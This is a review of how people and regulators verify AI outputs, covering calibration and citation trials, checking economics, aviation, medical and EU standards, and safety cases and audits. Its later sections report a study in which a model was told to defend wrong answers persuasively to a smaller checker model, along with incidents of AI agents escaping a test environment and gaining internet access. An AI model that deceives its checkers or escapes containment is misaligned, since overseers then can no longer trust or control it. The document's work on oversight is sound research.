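In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to the answer. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

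When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a random right answer above a random wrong one only about 60% of the time (an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time (an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78), so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This could partly be because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% right. But that doesn't explain the low AUC, which would stay the same if everyone's estimates were 20 points too high.

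In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence followed the wording. It also rose with length, although the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. (Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its reasoning worse. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 gave the right answer but added that the carts might be moving in different directions.)

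When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's probability, participants were better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one. Across all the exam questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

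### People with AI against the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means people with AI did better.

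| People with AI compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given a score of about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People with the AI came close to this limit on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better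 at knowing when to overrule the AI.

The losses occurred mostly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. For writing and other creative tasks, the average was positive (+0.19), but with only 34 results, this could have been due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments, and none of the experiments used the language models of 2026. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

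### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

According to Fok and Weld, an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She can then rely on the AI when it is right and solve the maze herself when it isn't, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is often wrong. However, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the AI's answer wrong, because the maze may have another way through.

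Highlighting the text behind an answer helps users check some answers but not others. If an AI system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user can't confirm the label from the highlighted words, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible.

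Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. This happened in three of the other 24, and in those three people did about as well with the AI when it gave no explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the studies used different tasks. A stricter test would give people the same AI answers with explanations that allow verification and with explanations that don't.

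Explanations can persuade users even when they don't help them check the output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

### Trials of citations

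Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries used an AI system's citations. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and links to its sources. They judged whether any source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

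The study's counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors therefore did better with CORA than without it, but worse than CORA alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI was more accurate than the people using it.

The cases where the doctor and CORA disagreed show how much the citations mattered:

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
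|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable on average. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors found a supportive source and 66% of the time when they didn't. But an apparently supportive source did the most harm in the few cases where the answer was wrong.

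The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to say a source supported it, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. All the doctors saw citations, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done with the answers alone.

### Trials of uncertainty displays and prediction sets

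In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red. Participants could search the web and open links to check the answers.

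None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, which isn't an improvement in itself when half the answers are wrong. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model. People who saw a score for each step also checked less themselves, possibly because they relied on the scores instead.

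Highlighting words according to the model's probabilities may mislead users, because the probability of a word isn't the probability that the statement is true. A word's probability can be low just because several synonyms would also have fit. Small differences in how a system words its uncertainty can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

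The review of AI advisors describes another randomised trial, in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. It tested a permanent warning, highlighted words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some settings, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. A warning that makes people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce reliance on wrong answers without helping people tell which answers to trust.

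Prediction sets give a different kind of warning, because a longer list of possible answers means the model is less sure. In 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, whose size varies from case to case, than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. In another 2024 experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that prediction sets were no better than the model's single best guess for labelling easy images, but had some advantage on images unlike the training data.

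### When checking is worth the cost

Even a user who could check every answer may have good reason not to. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, given what the user knows about it, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and k the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking pays when

p × C > k.

Suppose an accountant uses a model to read invoices. An error costs her firm $200 and a check costs $4 of her time, so she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 2%.

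| Error rate | Expected loss per unchecked invoice | Cheaper policy | Errors left in 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | Check all | 0 |
| 1% | $2 | Check none | 10 |

More errors stay in the accounts with the better model, because looking for them is no longer worth her time. Her firm still saves money, since checking 1,000 invoices costs $4,000 and ten errors cost $2,000.

She could do better if she knew where the errors were likely to be. Suppose eight of the ten are among 100 invoices that the model marks as doubtful. Checking only those costs $400, and the two errors she misses cost another $400, for a total of $800. So it matters whether people can tell a doubtful answer from a safe one.

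The calculation can go wrong when a few errors cost far more than the rest. If one error in 100 costs $50,000, the average error costs about $700, and even at a 1% error rate she should check everything. But such an error affects only one invoice in 10,000. After 1,000 invoices there is a 90% chance that she hasn't seen one, so she will probably keep assuming that errors cost $200. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one harmed by an error. For example, a doctor who skips a check saves her own time, but an error she misses can harm the patient.

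People who keep checking may get worse at it as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If a check catches a share d of errors, it is worthwhile only when p × d × C > k, so a fall in d makes checking even less worthwhile.

Most of the experiments above measure accuracy but not k. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual measure of human-AI teamwork counts any improvement over the better of the human or the AI working alone as a success, no matter how small it is or how much time it takes.

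### Questioning a model when the checker makes mistakes

A user who can't check a whole argument can still ask the model for details and check those. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this limits the chance of accepting a false claim. Their theory builds on interactive proofs, but allows for a user who sometimes gets a check wrong.

Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). There is a standard random test of such a claim that needs much less arithmetic than doing the multiplication again. If the claimed product is wrong, the test passes it with probability at most q = 0.5. Suppose the user carries out the test correctly with probability c = 0.99. In the worst case, a wrong product passes every time she makes a mistake, so the chance that it passes one test is at most

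1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

She rejects the claim as soon as a test fails. If she wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, she needs five passes in a row, because 0.505⁴ is about 0.065 and 0.505⁵ is about 0.033. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of limit holds whatever the model writes, even if it adapts its replies to her questions, under these conditions:

- The claim and the records she checks it against stay fixed.
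- Each check that counts has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. She can ensure this by choosing what to check at random.
- She carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the model's replies are confusing.
- She fixes the number of passes in advance.

An ordinary conversation with a chatbot meets few of these conditions. If a user asks "are you sure?" and gets a fluent defence, she learns almost nothing, because the chatbot could defend a false claim just as fluently. Clarifying questions can help her decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

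Extra checks also make the user more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. With five tests at 99% reliability, a true claim passes at least 95% of the time, provided the model always supplies what she needs. The trade-off is much worse if each check covers only a small part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. A user who does 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 random checks to reach the 5% limit, and would almost certainly make a mistake along the way. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks.

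Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the checker and left out the formal rule for counting passes. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 of 198 when they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. On a harder set of questions, with Sonnet arguing for its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones.

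The evidence on people is older and not very encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

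## How verification standards are being applied to learned predictors

Regulators make a system's developer produce evidence before anyone relies on the system, and rarely leave pilots or patients to judge its outputs one at a time. Most of their rules about that evidence date from when people wrote all software.

### Aircraft software

An engineer who writes conventional flight software starts from a requirement, for example that the system must warn the pilot when the aircraft descends too fast near the ground. She breaks it into smaller requirements, writes code for each one and records the links between them. An inspector can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. He can also see how much of the code the tests ran and which branches they missed.

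These checks reveal very little about a neural network. Suppose one of the 13,000 parameters in a collision-avoidance network is 0.37. No requirement specifies that value, and changing it slightly could shift many of the network's scores a little. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single test can run nearly every line of it. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 analysis by an industry standards committee, explains why engineers can't reliably apply existing aviation standards to AI. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training.

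The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished model, an approach it calls learning assurance. The applicant declares an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work. It then has to show that its data represent those conditions and are correctly labelled, that the model performs as well on new cases from the domain as on its training data (generalisation), and that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output.

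Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. It declares five lighting conditions, four kinds of weather, six runway surfaces and ten ranges of distance, which make 1,200 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below about 1% in one combination takes 300 independent images without an error, so showing it for every combination takes 360,000. Neighbouring frames of one video don't count as independent. The company might also have left out a condition that matters, such as snow covering half the markings.

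Even a 1% error rate is far above the one in a billion that regulators can require of flight software, and testing can't close that gap. The aircraft's other systems have to compensate for the camera's errors, perhaps by comparing its output with satellite navigation. Relying on the pilot to catch the errors is not enough by itself. EASA asks for a workable human role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system, and warns that people may trust the system's outputs too much or too little.

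Much of this was still in draft in late 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August.

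A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been developing the main industry standard since 2019. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

### Medicines

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a seven-step framework for assessing the credibility of AI that supports decisions about drugs. The company first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the risk based on both how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs. The remaining steps are to plan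 the tests, run them, report the results with any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. Every participant in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours, and the company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's risk is high because its output alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. The manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing each batch, so the release decision depends less on the model.

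A company whose evidence falls short can therefore collect more or give the model a smaller role. The framework leaves out drug discovery, where later laboratory work and clinical trials test the model's output anyway.

### Discovery claims in physics

Particle physicists set a standard for the whole measurement and derive from it the requirements for any learned component. Suppose a classifier selects 10,500 collisions that might contain a new particle, when physicists expected 10,000 from ordinary background alone. The standard deviation of a count that size is about √10,000 = 100, so the excess is five standard deviations, the field's usual threshold for a discovery. Background alone would produce an excess at least this large about once in 3.5 million experiments.

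If the share of background that the classifier lets through is uncertain by 1%, that adds another uncertainty of 100 collisions. The combined uncertainty is √(100² + 100²), or about 141, so the excess falls to 3.5 standard deviations. Background alone would produce an excess that large about once in 5,000 experiments.

The classifier can be wrong about many individual collisions without invalidating the claim. A poor classifier makes a new particle harder to detect, but it doesn't create false discoveries as long as physicists know how much background it accepts. They can measure this on real collisions in which the particle can't appear. Simulated collisions are not enough, because the classifier may respond to a detail that the simulation gets wrong.

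If a program tries 1,000 possible masses and reports the largest excess, the chance of a false discovery rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 3,500, so physicists need a record of everything it tried. They also need to take particular care with programs that choose which collisions to record, because the detector permanently discards the rest.

Most sciences have no threshold like this, and some researchers use reporting checklists instead. REFORMS, which Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 others published in 2024, has 32 questions for any study based on machine learning. TRIPOD+AI, from the same year, has 27 items for models that predict patients' health. A checklist records what researchers say they did but doesn't confirm that they did it. Filling one in can still help them notice data leakage, for instance if they have to state whether they kept the test patients out of every step, including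 the choice of genes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which covers many fields, sets no minimum accuracy. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The maker of a tumour detector could truthfully declare 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity even if only 9% of the detector's alarms in a screening programme were correct.

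Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. But the standards fell behind schedule. The first draft released for public comment, on quality management, came out in October 2025, ten months before the duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

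The EU AI Act applies to aviation through that sector's own law, and EASA wrote its 2025 specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Safety cases

Test results, operating conditions and human checks support a decision only if someone explains how they fit together. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

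Suppose a hospital's radiologists read every chest scan but have a backlog. The hospital wants its detector to choose which scans they read today, while the rest wait up to seven days. About 100 of its 10,000 scans a year show a tumour. The main claim is that the detector will delay the diagnosis of no more than about five tumours a year, none by more than a week. A skeleton of the case could look like this:

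| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector receives only adult chest scans from the hospital's two scanners | Tests of a filter that rejects other scans | A scanner's software changes |
| It misses at most 5% of tumours on those scans | 6 misses among 300 confirmed tumours, so probably below 4% | The test patients differ from today's |
| The miss rate stays below 5% | Radiologists read every scan, so misses come to light within a week | Radiologists read the unflagged scans less carefully |
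| A miss causes a wait of at most seven days and no lasting harm | Records of reading times, clinical studies of short delays | Staff shortages lengthen the wait |

The main claim depends on all four. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

Suppose the hospital later decides that nobody needs to read the scans the detector clears. The network and its test results haven't changed, but a missed tumour could now go unnoticed for months, and the hospital would no longer learn how often that happens. The last two claims no longer have evidence to support them, so the hospital needs a new case.

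*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a similar argument for much more capable systems. The developer trains the AI through a debate game and has to defend four claims: that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game, that the system rarely makes mistakes there, that its error rate won't drift too far during use, and that it can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. The last claim is much harder to defend for an AI agent than for the detector, because a single error by an agent that can run code might cause enormous damage, while each of the detector's misses affects one patient.

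Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the safety case method transfers to highly capable AI at all. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the environment it will operate in. They can miss risks that are their responsibility if the boundary is too narrow, or have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, so a safety case with its boundary at the edge of that environment would have missed the harm.

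### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases usually cover deployment, but the paper extends them to training because a model can do harm while it is still being trained. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

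*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜), describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation has to explain how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument's claims. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument.

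OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with tighter controls, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

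In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against requiring companies to stop development when outside auditors reject their safety case for deploying a model. He argues that this acts too late and ignores dangers such as the theft of research ideas. His more fundamental objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

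OpenAI's plan applies during training, so it avoids part of the first objection. It doesn't answer the second, because although the dissent report and the vetoes make it more likely that someone will notice a bad argument, they don't provide a good one.

### Whether evidence survives an update

Two supporting claims in the hospital's safety case are that the filter works and that a miss causes only a short wait. Neither depends on the detector's weights, so the evidence for them still holds if the vendor retrains the detector. The hospital does have to measure the miss rate again, with some fresh scans because the vendor may have fitted its model to the old ones.

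An update that reduces a detector's overall error rate can still introduce errors that its users don't expect. Suppose the old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans and the new one on 30. The update might have fixed 40 errors and introduced 20 on scans that the old version got right. A radiologist who had learned when to distrust the old version would have no experience with those 20 errors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model. Performance recovered as users got used to the new version, but patients could be harmed in the meantime. Two hospitals that retrain the same product on their own records can also end up with detectors that give different results for identical patients.

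Hatherley discusses several remedies, including explanations that compare the old and new versions, and training that discourages new errors on cases the old version got right. He finds that each has significant limits or risks. Discouraging new errors, for example, may mean giving up some improvement elsewhere.

The FDA lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future updates. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model each time, and what risks the changes bring. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. For instance, a vendor could plan to retrain its tumour detector every year and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of tumours in a fresh test set. These releases wouldn't need a new application, but extending the detector to children would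 if the plan didn't cover it. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale.

Planning of this kind is much harder for a frontier model, because its developer often can't predict what further training will enable it to do. Writing the safety case also takes time. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release its successor in October. A developer working at that pace has to reuse most of each safety case, and someone has to decide which parts still hold.

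### Who checks the checkers

The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies with less revenue that train such models have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and telling the state about serious incidents.

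The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, requires each developer above a revenue threshold to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the bill's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

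The audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The developer chooses the thresholds at which that framework treats a model as dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could pass by following them. The audit doesn't test whether a chatbot's medical answers are right, since ordinary errors fall far below the bill's definition of catastrophe.

To keep auditors honest, the bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

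The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for external auditors, as well as an internal team and a board committee to oversee the results. But the accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it doesn't settle what auditors must test or who they will be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could give auditors a common standard, although the companies being audited would have helped write it.

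Outside evaluators can find problems even after a developer has tightened its own checks. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

The public, however, can't repeat the auditors' work. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders can't confirm that the system a company tested is the one they are using, or that the published transcript of a test is complete. Tang wants the public to be able to replay such tests, and compares AI with operating systems, for which developers can publish a hash value, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. A matching hash would show that auditors and users had the same model, but not that the auditors had asked the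 right questions.

Under EASA's approach to aviation, a checking tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs without that verification, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk. OpenAI's guidelines include automated reviews of training data and AI agents that find and repair faulty training environments. Under EASA's approach, those agents would also need approval unless someone independently checked everything they did.
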